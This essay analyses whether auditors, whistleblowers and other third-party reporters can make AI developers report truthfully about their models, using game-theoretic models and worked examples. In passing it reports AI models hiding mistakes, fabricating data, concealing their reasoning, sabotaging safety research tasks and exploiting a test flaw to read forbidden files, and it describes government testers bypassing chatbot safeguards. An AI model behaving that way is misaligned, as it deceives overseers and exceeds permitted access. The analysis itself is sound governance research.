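# Can third-party reporting make AI developers tell the truth about their systems?

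## The problem of a developer that knows more than its audience

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release, for example to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They then publish a description of what they found. Regulators, customers and the public rely mostly on this description, because they usually cannot use the model yet and never see most of the test records. One remedy is third-party reporting, in which someone other than the company, such as an auditor, an employee, a hired tester or a journalist, gets the means to say that the description is false. It is unclear whether this makes the company's own account more truthful, because an auditor may depend on the company for its fees and an employee may have a grudge.

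In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The level comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own scale for dangerous capabilities, and requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI therefore wrote the scale, ran evaluations, and assigned the grade that determined what it had to do before release. It reported a grade that required stronger safeguards, but it would have had the same control over the grade if it had preferred a lower one.

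*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, observes that AI companies know the most about their models' capabilities and risks. It cites tobacco and oil companies as precedents. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues chose these cases because disclosure had failed in them, so the cases don't show how often it fails. They do show that a company's public statements can differ from what it knows privately for decades.

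### What the accounts consist of

The main document is the system card (also "model card" or "model report"), a technical report on how a developer built and tested a model and what limits and safeguards the model has. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue for a judgement about how dangerous their systems are. Incident reports describe things that went wrong. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) covers OpenAI's disclosure of six cases in which models hid mistakes or made up data, and the company's plan for reporting such cases in future.

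Developers also report to governments. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains the company's replies to an official questionnaire on matters such as how it classifies risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a safety and security report before they put a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains, and must report serious incidents within days. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls on 2 August 2026.

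These documents contain many favourable comparisons. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. But the documents also include unfavourable findings. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that an outside partner had watched it exploit a flaw in a test environment to read files it should not have reached. A developer that only wanted to look good would have had reason to leave both findings out.

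### Misleading without a false sentence

A developer chooses which tests to run, which results to publish and how to phrase them, and each choice can mislead readers even when every sentence is true. This is probably a bigger worry than outright fabrication.

The clearest example is a developer's choice of test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three model reports from spring 2025 with a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on its model o3 included a virology test that asks a model to find the fault in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this task. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on the version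 it recommends, in which the model must pick out all the correct options. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have missed this difference because scores on it had already levelled off.

Nothing here suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead readers. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, and OpenAI clearly explained a similar change to another test. Readers still get the wrong impression, which matters for any scheme that relies on reporters, because a reporter looking for false statements would find none here.

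Omission works in much the same way. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but gave no scores for human experts. Reed and colleagues added them from published sources. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test. "Better than the last Gemini" and "about as good as an expert or better" both fairly describe the model's results, but only the second would cause concern. None of the three developers said what result would have overturned its conclusion. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the broader complaint that the companies usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

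Sometimes a developer's reports omit a whole category of risk. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and follow them. OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had assigned no tier in any category in its major releases since then, including Astra. It had graded the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, the watchdog group that raised the matter. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance.

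Readers can notice a missing tier if the developer promised one, but unreported tests are harder to detect. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a template for describing evaluations in which developers address this "file-drawer" risk and state whether the results come from a different version of the model than the one they released. Unreported failures can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose such a model passes any single version of a safety test one time in five. A developer that tries five independent versions will get at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If it reports only the passing results, the card will be accurate but give readers little evidence that the model is safe.

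Vague wording also protects a developer, because nobody can show a vague sentence to be false. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave zero points for a system-card sentence on how OpenAI acquires training data. The sentence lists public information and information from partners, users and trainers, which is hard to dispute but reveals very little about method. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and, as Fortune (2026) reported, that the wording was "ambiguous". If a developer can decide afterwards what its commitment meant, a reporter has very little basis for showing that the developer broke it.

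A developer that discloses everything still chooses what to emphasize. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula reviewed Anthropic's card for the two 2026 models. The card included a finding by the UK's AI safety institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The researchers thought Anthropic had placed this finding quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation and called the pattern industry-wide.

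*From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule) rated 412 claims from model cards and evaluation reports and judged 38.1% of them well supported. Of the safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% had no support at all. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of five leading models and also found the largest gaps in safety-critical categories, above all deceptive behaviour, though language models did the scoring. An unsupported claim may be true, but readers have to take it on trust.

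Demand from users does not seem to close the gap. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the repository Hugging Face and found that the depth of a model's safety documentation had practically no relation to its popularity but was predicted by who had made it.

### Three roles and two kinds of message

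Game theory has terms for this situation. The *sender*, usually the developer here, has private information and sends a message about it. The *receiver* acts on the message, and may be a regulator, a customer or the public. A *reporter* is anyone other than the sender who can tell the receiver that the message is false. Sometimes the reporter is a receiver who acted on a false message and warns later receivers. A *flag* is a reporter's statement that a particular message is false or misleading. A *false flag* is a flag against a truthful message, whether by mistake or on purpose.

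Much depends on what kind of message the sender can send. *Cheap talk* is free to send, binds nobody, and cannot be checked. "We found no serious risk", said about a model that nobody else can test, is close to cheap talk. Under *verifiable disclosure*, the sender backs its messages with evidence, so it can withhold facts but cannot invent them. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) uses a formal definition that goes back to the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which a message is a set of possible states of the world that must include the true one. If a model's true score on a hazard test is 44, the developer may say "44" or, more vaguely, "between 40 and 60" or "under 90", but it may not say "under 40", which is false.

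If senders may be vague but may not lie, those with bad news can still fail to hide it, as Milgrom showed in 1981. The developer with the lowest hazard score gains by proving it. A receiver who gets no proof from a developer then knows that its score is not the lowest, which gives the developer with the second-lowest score a reason to prove its own. This continues until only the developer with the highest score stays silent, and receivers can infer its score from that. Economists call this unravelling. It requires cheap and reliable evidence. When checking is expensive or sometimes impossible, a silent developer may have bad news or may merely lack proof, a result that *Verification Required* (2026) traces to Ronald Dye's work of 1985.

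A real system card contains both claims that outsiders can check and claims that they can't. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a public model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 publicly, so nobody outside the company could do this for that model. Claims that outsiders can't check still carry some legal risk, since breaking SB 53 can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation. But that sum is small compared with the value of releasing a leading model, so it is a reasonable first approximation to treat these claims as cheap talk.

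### Five features of a reporting arrangement

Reporters vary widely, but five features are enough to describe any arrangement: what the reporter can see, whom it tells, what happens when it flags something, who pays it or can hurt it, and whether it can flag falsely.

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits on behalf of the US Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They bypassed the safeguards of all four and got information useful for an attack from each in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They saw only what an ordinary user sees. They told Congress and, a month later, the public. The detailed findings don't name the individual platforms, so customers could not use them to choose a safer one. The developers do not pay GAO and can do little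 to hurt it. It is less clear whether GAO avoids flagging problems wrongly. It withheld its prompts and methods, which makes its findings hard to repeat, and it agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance.

An evaluator that works with the developer can see more than GAO did, but it is less independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as the public. A select few got early or privileged access, usually under confidential contracts. The developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work, and they depend on its goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The paper cites Enron and Wirecard, where auditors drew most of their revenue from a few large clients.

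Employees may see the most. According to *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (IBTimes UK, 2026), the news site Axios reported in November 2026 that some unreleased models at the two companies had concealed how they reached their answers. Axios cited more than two dozen sources. Employees have good reason to stay anonymous, since their employer can dismiss them for talking, but anonymity makes it hard for the receiver to judge whether a source is well placed, mistaken or acting on a grudge. A flag is also a message, and if sending it takes no effort or risk and nobody can check it, it is cheap talk too.

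### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a developer has built a system that is safe with probability 0.7. The developer knows whether the system is safe, but the regulator knows only the probability. The regulator allows release only if it is at least 80% sure the system is safe. This threshold makes sense if releasing an unsafe system does four times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good, because the expected benefit of release at 80% is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Release is worth 10 to the developer whether or not the system is safe, and no release is worth 0. The developer can say "safe" or "unsafe", and nobody can check whether the claim is true.

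Suppose the regulator took the word "safe" at face value. A developer with an unsafe system would then get 10 by lying and 0 by telling the truth. That difference of 10 is its *gain from lying*, written V. So it says "safe", as the developer with a safe system does, and the regulator, who can work this out, learns nothing from the word:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{“safe”}) = \frac{0.7 \times 1}{0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1} = 0.7$$

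The regulator still puts the chance that the system is safe at 70%, below its threshold, so nothing is released. This is bad for both sides, even though nobody has been fooled. If the developer could commit to telling the truth before knowing whether its system was safe, its expected payoff would be 0.7 × 10 = 7 instead of 0, and the public would get the safe systems without the unsafe ones. Developers therefore have a reason to want a credible reporter, at least before they see the test results.

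If developers could always prove that their safe systems were safe, the problem would be solved. Developers with safe systems would provide proof, the regulator would conclude that any system without proof was unsafe, and exactly the 70% of systems that are safe would be released. If only half of the safe systems could be proven safe, the regulator would put the probability that a system without proof was safe at 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.30), or about 54%, and the other half of the safe systems would not be released.

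The example leaves out accidents that would cost the developer money, and *lie aversion*, a dislike of lying for its own sake. Either would lower the gain from lying.

Third-party reporting can serve two goals. One is *truthful reporting by the sender*, meaning that the developer says what it knows. The other is *accurate belief in the receiver*, meaning that the regulator's confidence is high when the system is safe and low when it is not. A reporter who caught every lie would give the regulator accurate beliefs even if developers with unsafe systems kept saying "safe". Truthful reporting can also fail to produce accurate beliefs. A false flag can make a regulator disbelieve an honest developer, and OpenAI's two scores of 59% were true but left readers knowing less than they thought. Counting lies measures truthful reporting, while scoring receivers' guesses measures accurate belief, so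 two studies of the same reporting rule can reach different conclusions about whether it worked.

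## What theory says about senders who can be caught lying

In the worked example, the regulator ignores the word "safe" because the developer would say it whatever its tests had shown. At the other extreme, a developer that could withhold results but never misstate them might end up revealing nearly everything. A reporter who catches some lies but not others puts the developer somewhere between these extremes. Game theorists have worked out where it falls under various assumptions, several of which fit AI developers badly.

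### Cheap talk when interests partly agree

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when a sender wants nearly, but not exactly, what the receiver wants, it reports only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose a model's hazard is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The regulator wants safeguards of matching strength, the developer wants them 10 points weaker, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. Exact reports won't work, because if the regulator took them at face value, a developer at 60 would say 50. Two rough messages can work if "low" means below 70 and "high" means above 70. The regulator then sets safeguards at 35 or 85, the middle of each range. A developer at exactly 70 wants safeguards of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Developers below 70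 do better with "low" and those above 70 with "high".

If the two sides differ by only 1 point, the same calculation allows up to seven ranges. At 5 points it allows three, and at 25 points or more it allows only one, so the message conveys no information. The ranges are widest at the low end. With a 5-point difference, they run from 0 to 53, 53 to 87 and 87 to 100. The most reassuring message is the vaguest because developers are most tempted to overuse it.

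Crawford and Sobel proved a general version of this. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better the closer the two sides' interests are, provided they settle on the equilibrium with the most ranges. (In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.) Kono and Kandori (2021) found and fixed errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, and the theorem stands. Shared interests make informative talk possible but don't guarantee it, because there is always also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals nothing (*Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, 2023).

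Extra rounds of talk would not help in the worked example, because the developer wants its system released whatever its tests show. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that in a model where every kind of sender wants the same response, talk alone conveys nothing, however many rounds there are. Every sender would choose whichever conversation got the better response.

### Evidence that the sender cannot forge

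In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), Navin Kartik credits the theory of verifiable disclosure to 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and Milgrom. Unravelling, in which silence eventually reveals bad results, requires more than honest documents.

The receiver has to know both that the sender has proof to show and which way the sender would like to mislead it. A developer that sells a security product may want customers to think its model is very good at finding software flaws and regulators to think it is not. If it publishes no score, neither audience can safely assume the worst. Receivers also have to act on their suspicion, and a regulator may be unable to if the law lets it act only on proven faults.

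How far unravelling goes depends on the cost of proof. If a developer loses 1 for every point of hazard the regulator believes in, and proof costs 10, then developers below 80 on the earlier hazard scale prove their scores and the rest stay silent. The regulator assumes silent developers score 90, the average of those above 80. A developer at exactly 80 therefore loses 90 whether it stays silent or proves its score, because proof leaves it with a loss of 80 for the hazard plus 10 for the proof. If proof costs 30, the cut-off falls to 40 and most developers stay silent. If proof costs 50 or more, no developer proves its score.

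Having more than one sender can help. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) cites earlier results in which competing senders reveal everything, both in cheap talk and in verifiable disclosure. In AI, this would require rivals to know enough about each other's systems to contradict a false account, and they often don't.

### Making lies costly or detectable

Kartik's model gives the sender a cost of lying. At zero cost the model is cheap talk, at infinite cost it is verifiable disclosure, and in between the amount of deception depends on the cost. In an extension of *Truth and Deception* (2026), the receiver does not know how much the sender gains from a favourable impression. In that case, a positive cost of lying makes messages less noisy, and both the sender and the receiver may prefer this to no cost. The paper's main model compares penalties for lying with penalties for deception. That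 distinction matters for AI developers because a penalty for false statements does not apply to a system card that is accurate but selective.

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) models a sender who faces no direct penalty for lying but may be detected. The sender knows which of two states is true and reports one of them. A detector then raises an alarm with probability β if the message is false and α if it is true. The receiver sees the message and any alarm, and guesses the state. The model reduces to cheap talk if the alarm is random, and to verifiable disclosure if the detector is perfect. The main application is network security, where a defender can disguise a decoy computer as a working one, or the reverse, and an attacker decides whether to attack it.

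Two of their assumptions limit how far the results apply to AI developers. First, the sender always wants the receiver to guess wrong, whereas a developer with a safe system wants the regulator to guess right. Second, the only consequence of an alarm is that the receiver disbelieves the message; the sender faces no penalty. Under these assumptions, the sender does not always tell the truth in any equilibrium. If the receiver is nearly certain of the state beforehand, it ignores both the message and the alarm. In a middle range of uncertainty, the alarm matters, and the sender mixes truth and lies.

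How often the sender tells the truth in that middle range depends on the detector's errors. Suppose the receiver's two possible mistakes are equally bad. If the detection rate β and the false-alarm rate α add up to more than 1, which Pawlick and colleagues call an aggressive detector, the share of true messages is β/(α + β). A detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 30% of truths yields 75% true messages. A cautious detector that catches 50% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truths yields only about 34%. Receivers are misled less than that low share suggests, because those who expect false messages can partly correct for them by inferring the opposite.

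The detector that makes senders most truthful differs from the one that serves the receiver best. In numerical runs, the receiver did better with more accurate detectors and, at a given accuracy, did best when the two error rates were equal. A regulator that wants accurate beliefs would therefore tune third-party reporting differently from one that wants truthful developers.

Pawlick and colleagues also found that a deceptive sender can gain when the receiver has a better detector. In a numerical example where 10% of a defender's computers were decoys, the defender did best when the attacker had the most accurate of three detectors. An attacker with a poor detector ignored it and attacked everything, including the valuable working machines, while one with a good detector paid attention to alarms and sometimes withdrew. The finding does not hold in general, because when 40% of the computers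 were decoys, the defender did best against the least accurate detector.

### A reporter who catches half the lies

An AI developer can gain from a reporter for a simpler reason. Return to the developer whose system is safe with probability 0.7 and the regulator who needs to be 80% sure. Add a reporter who flags a false "safe" with probability q = 0.5 and never flags a true one. If developers with unsafe systems still always say "safe", an unflagged "safe" now means more than it did:

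$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{“safe”, no flag}) = \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.7}{0.85} \approx 82\%$$

The regulator is now sure enough to release every unflagged system. All the safe systems get out, which never happened without the reporter, but so do half of the unsafe ones. A developer with an unsafe system used to get nothing by lying and now gets 5 on average, because the regulator believes a claim of "safe" unless the reporter flags the system.

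Averaged over safe and unsafe systems, the developer's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, more than the 7 it would get by committing to honesty. With the harm of an unsafe release still set at 4, the public's expected benefit is only 0.7 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.1, compared with 0.7 if developers told the truth. The regulator's beliefs have become more accurate, but developers lie as often as before.

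A weaker reporter might achieve nothing. Unflagged claims reach the 80% threshold only if q is at least about 0.42. If q is lower and there is no penalty for lying, the regulator releases nothing.

### How large the penalty has to be

To make the developer truthful, the arrangement has to make lying unprofitable. Suppose a flag blocks release and costs the developer a penalty L. A developer with an unsafe system gets 0 by telling the truth. If it lies, it gains V when the reporter misses the lie and loses L when the reporter catches it. Telling the truth is at least as good if

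$$(1-q)V - qL \le 0, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad q(V+L) \ge V.$$

If a release is worth V = 10 and the reporter catches half of all lies (q = 0.5), the penalty L must be at least 10, the full value of the release, to deter lying. If the reporter catches one lie in ten, L must be at least 90. A penalty of 1, a tenth of the release's value, deters lying only if the reporter catches at least about 91% of lies.

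The formula assumes that the developer knows q, cares only about its average payoff and can pay the fine. Small companies may not be able to pay. If a company can lose at most 20, a larger fine deters it no more than a fine of 20 would, so deterrence requires a reporter who catches at least a third of lies. The formula also assumes that every flag against a lie is upheld. If a developer has an even chance of getting such a flag overturned, the effective q is half the rate at which lies are flagged.

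A penalty too small to stop lying can still reduce it. With q = 0.3 and L = 10, if every developer with an unsafe system lied, an unflagged "safe" claim would be only 77% reliable. The regulator would then release nothing, and liars would risk the penalty for no gain. In equilibrium, developers with unsafe systems lie about 83% of the time, which makes unflagged claims exactly 80% reliable, and the regulator releases about 43% of the systems with such claims. Some safe systems are released, but the public gains nothing on average because 80% reliability is the break-even point.

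### What false flags do

Now suppose the reporter still catches half the lies but also flags 20% of truthful "safe" messages. Without a penalty, all the developers with unsafe systems go on lying, and

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{“safe”, no flag}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.15} = \frac{0.56}{0.71} \approx 79\%.$$

This is just below the threshold, so the regulator releases nothing, flagged or unflagged. The tipping point is a false-flag rate of one in seven (about 14%). The example is deliberately borderline, and a different starting probability would change that rate. But it shows that a modest error rate can cancel the whole benefit of a reporter who catches many lies.

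A penalty can restore the benefit, but it has to be neither too small nor too large. If the regulator can't tell false flags from correct ones, honest developers pay the penalty too. Writing f for the false-flag rate, a developer with a safe system expects (1 − f)V − fL from saying "safe", and it will speak up only if this is positive. Together with the deterrence condition, this gives

$$\frac{1-q}{q} \;\le\; \frac{L}{V} \;<\; \frac{1-f}{f}.$$

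If the reporter flags false accounts with probability q = 0.5 and honest ones with probability f = 0.2, the penalty must be at least 10 and less than 40. If the penalty is higher, honest developers would rather forgo release than risk a false flag. No penalty works unless the reporter flags false accounts more often than honest ones.

In this example, a penalty of 15 keeps developers honest only if the regulator commits to blocking flagged systems even though it believes they are safe. If the penalty stops developers with unsafe systems from saying "safe", every remaining flag is false, and a regulator who understood this would release the flagged systems too. But then a developer could lie, pay 15 half the time, and still come out 2.5 ahead on average. Without the commitment, the fine would have to be at least 20 to deter lying.

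The calculation treats q and f as fixed properties of the reporter, whereas a reporter with interests of its own chooses when to flag.

### When the sender reports again and again

Developers publish an account with every major model, so a lie that goes undetected this year may be exposed next year. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2021) studies a case like this among households with solar panels. The meter shows a household's consumption minus its solar production, but the utility wants to charge for all consumption. In the simplest version, the meter shows the full consumption with probability p in each round and otherwise shows zero. The household reports a figure no lower than the meter's. It pays for the reported amount, plus a penalty of r times the difference from its previous report.

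The utility never needs to prove a lie here. A household that reports zero will have to change its figure when the meter shows the truth, and the penalty falls on the change. In a game of T rounds, Wu and colleagues showed that the household tells the truth throughout if and only if

$$r \ge \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p - p(1-p)^{T-1}}.$$

With p = 0.5, the minimum penalty is 3 for two rounds, 2.3 for three, and close to 2 for long games. With p = 0.1, it falls from 19 for two rounds towards 10 as the game gets longer. The limit is 1/p because a household that lies until the meter exposes it avoids about 1/p rounds of payment, and a single penalty has to outweigh those savings. A longer game lowers the required penalty because exposure becomes more likely. At penalties somewhat below the minimum, the household's best strategy is what Wu and colleagues call "lying-till-busted". It reports zero until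 the meter first shows its full consumption, then tells the truth from then on. At still lower penalties, the household goes back to lying whenever the meter allows.

Under this mechanism, a household that lied last round and whose meter still shows zero will not correct its report, whatever the penalty rate, because the correction itself would trigger the penalty. A rule that punished AI developers for contradicting their earlier accounts would have the same flaw, unless it exempted voluntary corrections.

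The result also depends on consumption staying constant and on the utility knowing how often the meter reveals it. AI models change with each release, so a new hazard score may differ from the last even when both are honest. If the meter can show any amount between zero and the true figure, no finite penalty makes reports completely truthful. In a long game where all those amounts are equally likely, getting reports to at least 90% of the true figure requires a penalty rate of about 10, compared with about 2 for 50%.

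Reputation doesn't necessarily do the same job as fines, because a good reputation is valuable to a developer partly for the lies it makes believable. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) considers a patient sender whose cost of lying the receivers don't know. While receivers are still learning about the sender, every type of sender mixes truth and lies, and the type with the highest cost of lying tells the truth most often. Under certain conditions, a sender can get nearly the payoff it would get by committing in advance to its best mix of truth and lies. In the worked example, the developer's best mix is to admit to 42% of its unsafe systems and call the other 58% safe. The regulator is then exactly 80% sure that a system called safe is safe, and the developer earns 8.75 on average, compared with 7 for always telling the truth.

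### When checking costs money

A reporter's detection rate usually depends on how much someone pays for checking. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that hands out benefits according to what applicants claim about themselves. The agency announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, and the applicants then decide what to say. If several equilibria are possible, the agency assumes it will get the worst one.

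In the two-type example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An audit costs the agency 1, and an applicant caught falsely claiming the higher payment faces a penalty of 4. An applicant of the lower type therefore expects 2 − 4p from lying, where p is the audit rate, and gets 1 from telling the truth. Everyone is honest if the audit rate is above one in four, and everyone claims the higher payment if it is below. The deterrence condition gives the same threshold, since a successful lie gains 1, an exposed lie leaves the applicant 3 worse off than telling the truth, and 1/(1 + 3) is one in four. The agency's payoff jumps from 0.25 at the threshold to almost 1.875 just above it.

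Because of the jump, an agency with slightly too little money may get almost nothing for what it spends. Das and colleagues show the same for a fixed audit budget. If the agency in this example can afford to audit at most a quarter of applicants, there is an equilibrium in which every applicant claims the higher payment.

The agency also has to keep its promise to audit. Once everyone tells the truth, the agency finds no lies but still pays 1 for each audit, so it would stop auditing if it could decide again. If applicants expected it to stop, they would start lying. This is an argument for fixing the number of audits an AI regulator does in law, or paying for them in advance, so that a few years without findings don't lead to cuts.

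Larger penalties can replace some audits. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve its audit rate without changing applicants' incentives. Audits should also focus on claims for the largest payments. Nobody gains by falsely claiming the lowest payment, and similarly, a regulator has little reason to check a developer that admits its system is unsafe.

Enforcing honesty isn't always worthwhile, though. In simulations with three types of applicant, when most applicants belonged to the highest type, the best policy let everyone claim to be that type, because enforcing the truth would have cost more than the false claims did. That conclusion depends on how much harm a false claim causes, and a false safety claim about a dangerous model could do far more harm than an undeserved benefit payment.

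Das and colleagues assume a very large number of applicants and audits that always reveal whether the claim was true. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and an audit of a model can miss a dangerous capability. The paper leaves both small numbers of applicants and unreliable audits to future work.

### When developers design around the test

The discussion so far assumes that an account is either true or false. A regulator also has to decide what counts as failing, and a developer can shape its product around that definition. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, asked when a regulator who sees only a model's outputs can attract every provider that meets a requirement and exclude all others.

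Under this scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence that ties its permitted earnings to its model's test results. The regulator designs the licences so that a non-compliant provider can't expect to recover the fee, while a compliant one can expect a profit. Compliant providers therefore enter and non-compliant ones stay out, without the regulator ever needing to establish with certainty that a particular model has failed.

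Singh and colleagues proved that perfect sorting is possible if and only if the set of failing test-result distributions is closed and convex. Closure is a technical condition about borderline cases, and convexity means that any random mixture of two failing models also counts as failing.

Checklists usually violate this condition. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 85% of dangerous biology requests and 85% of dangerous hacking requests. Model A refuses all the biology requests but only 80% of the hacking requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to A or B at random refuses 90% of each kind and passes, although it has improved neither model. An attacker could repeat a request until the weaker model answered it.

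Singh and colleagues tested a similar case in a simulation. They prohibited three patterns of results and had a provider mix the three equally. A regulator that checked only for the listed patterns gave the provider a profitable licence. When the regulator also prohibited every mixture of them, the provider could not get a profitable licence and stayed out.

The regulator can fix a checklist by banning all mixtures of failing models, but this also excludes some providers that meet the requirement. Alternatively, it can replace the checklist with a limit on a single average, such as a weighted refusal rate across both kinds of request. The theorem allows that, but a strong result in one area can then offset a weak one in another, which is often what the checklist was meant to prevent.

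The theorem assumes that providers know how their models perform and enter only if they expect a profit. It also assumes that the test results come from the system customers will use. A developer that gave the regulator a more careful version would pass under any of these rules. A reporter would need access to the version on sale to catch it.

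## What theory says about reporters with interests of their own

A penalty deters lying only if someone flags enough of the lies. So far we have assumed that the reporter does this automatically, but real reporters choose whether to flag something. An auditor can take the developer's money and keep quiet, an employee may stay silent out of fear, a rival can attack a developer's honest account, and a journalist may stop looking when there is little left to find. The size of the penalty also affects these choices, so a regulator can't always make up for a weak reporter by raising it.

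### Buying the reporter's silence

Jean Tirole modelled collusion in 1986 with three players: a principal, an agent, and a supervisor whom the principal pays to watch the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence, which it can hide but not forge. The agent can bribe the supervisor to hide damaging evidence, so the principal has to make reporting worth more than the bribe.

In the worked example, suppose an auditor finds proof that a developer has called an unsafe system safe. A report would cost the developer the release, worth V = 10, and a penalty L of, say, 10. The developer would pay up to 20 for silence, so the regulator has to offer the auditor a reward R of at least 20. More generally, if each unit the developer spends is worth k to the auditor, the condition is

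$$R \ge k(V+L).$$

Keeping a bribe secret usually wastes part of it, which makes k less than 1. With k = 0.5, a reward of 10 is enough. But some favours are worth more to the auditor than what the developer gives up to provide them. A developer gives up little by granting early access to a new model, while an evaluator's business may depend on it, so k can exceed 1. Either way, a higher penalty raises the reward the regulator has to pay, because the developer has more to lose from a report.

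The reward also has to stay below the sanction, L. Beri and Baker (2026) point out in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that if the reward exceeded the sanction, a company and a whistleblower could break the law on purpose, collect the reward and split the difference. If bribes waste nothing, the reward must also be at least V + L, so no reward meets both conditions. If half of every bribe is wasted, the minimum falls to half of V + L, which is below L whenever L exceeds V. With V = 10 and L = 15, any reward from 12.5 to just under 15 works.

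A regulator can also make silence more expensive by having more reporters. If four employees each hold the proof and could each claim a reward, the developer has to buy off all four. With L back at 10, offering each of them a reward of 5 has the same effect as offering a single reporter 20.

Most of this theory was not written with AI in mind. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than theirs.

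### Retaliation and the case for a noisy response

An employee who refuses every bribe may still fear losing their job. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) study a regulator that wants to act on reports it can't verify, when the company can credibly threaten to retaliate if the regulator intervenes. They find that if the regulator follows the reports too closely, employees stop reporting. When the regulator intervenes only after a report, the intervention proves to the company that the employee reported, even if the company never sees the report itself.

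Suppose a guilty developer loses 10 if it is investigated and another 5, in lost skills and legal trouble, if it fires the employee. The employee would like to expose the developer but would rather keep the job. The developer threatens to fire the employee if there is an investigation.

If the regulator investigates half of the companies it has a report about and no others, the employee says nothing and the developer is not investigated. The developer loses nothing by making the threat, because it never has to carry it out.

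Now suppose the regulator also investigates 40% of the companies that no one has reported. The threat still silences the employee, but the developer may face an investigation anyway, and then it has to fire someone who said nothing. Its expected loss is 0.4 × (10 + 5) = 6. Without the threat, the employee would report, and the developer's expected loss would be 0.5 × 10 = 5. The developer is therefore better off dropping the threat, and the regulator gets its report.

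The noise also makes it harder for the developer to work out who talked. If it initially put the chance of a report at 50%, an investigation raises that to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%, rather than to 100% as it would without the noise.

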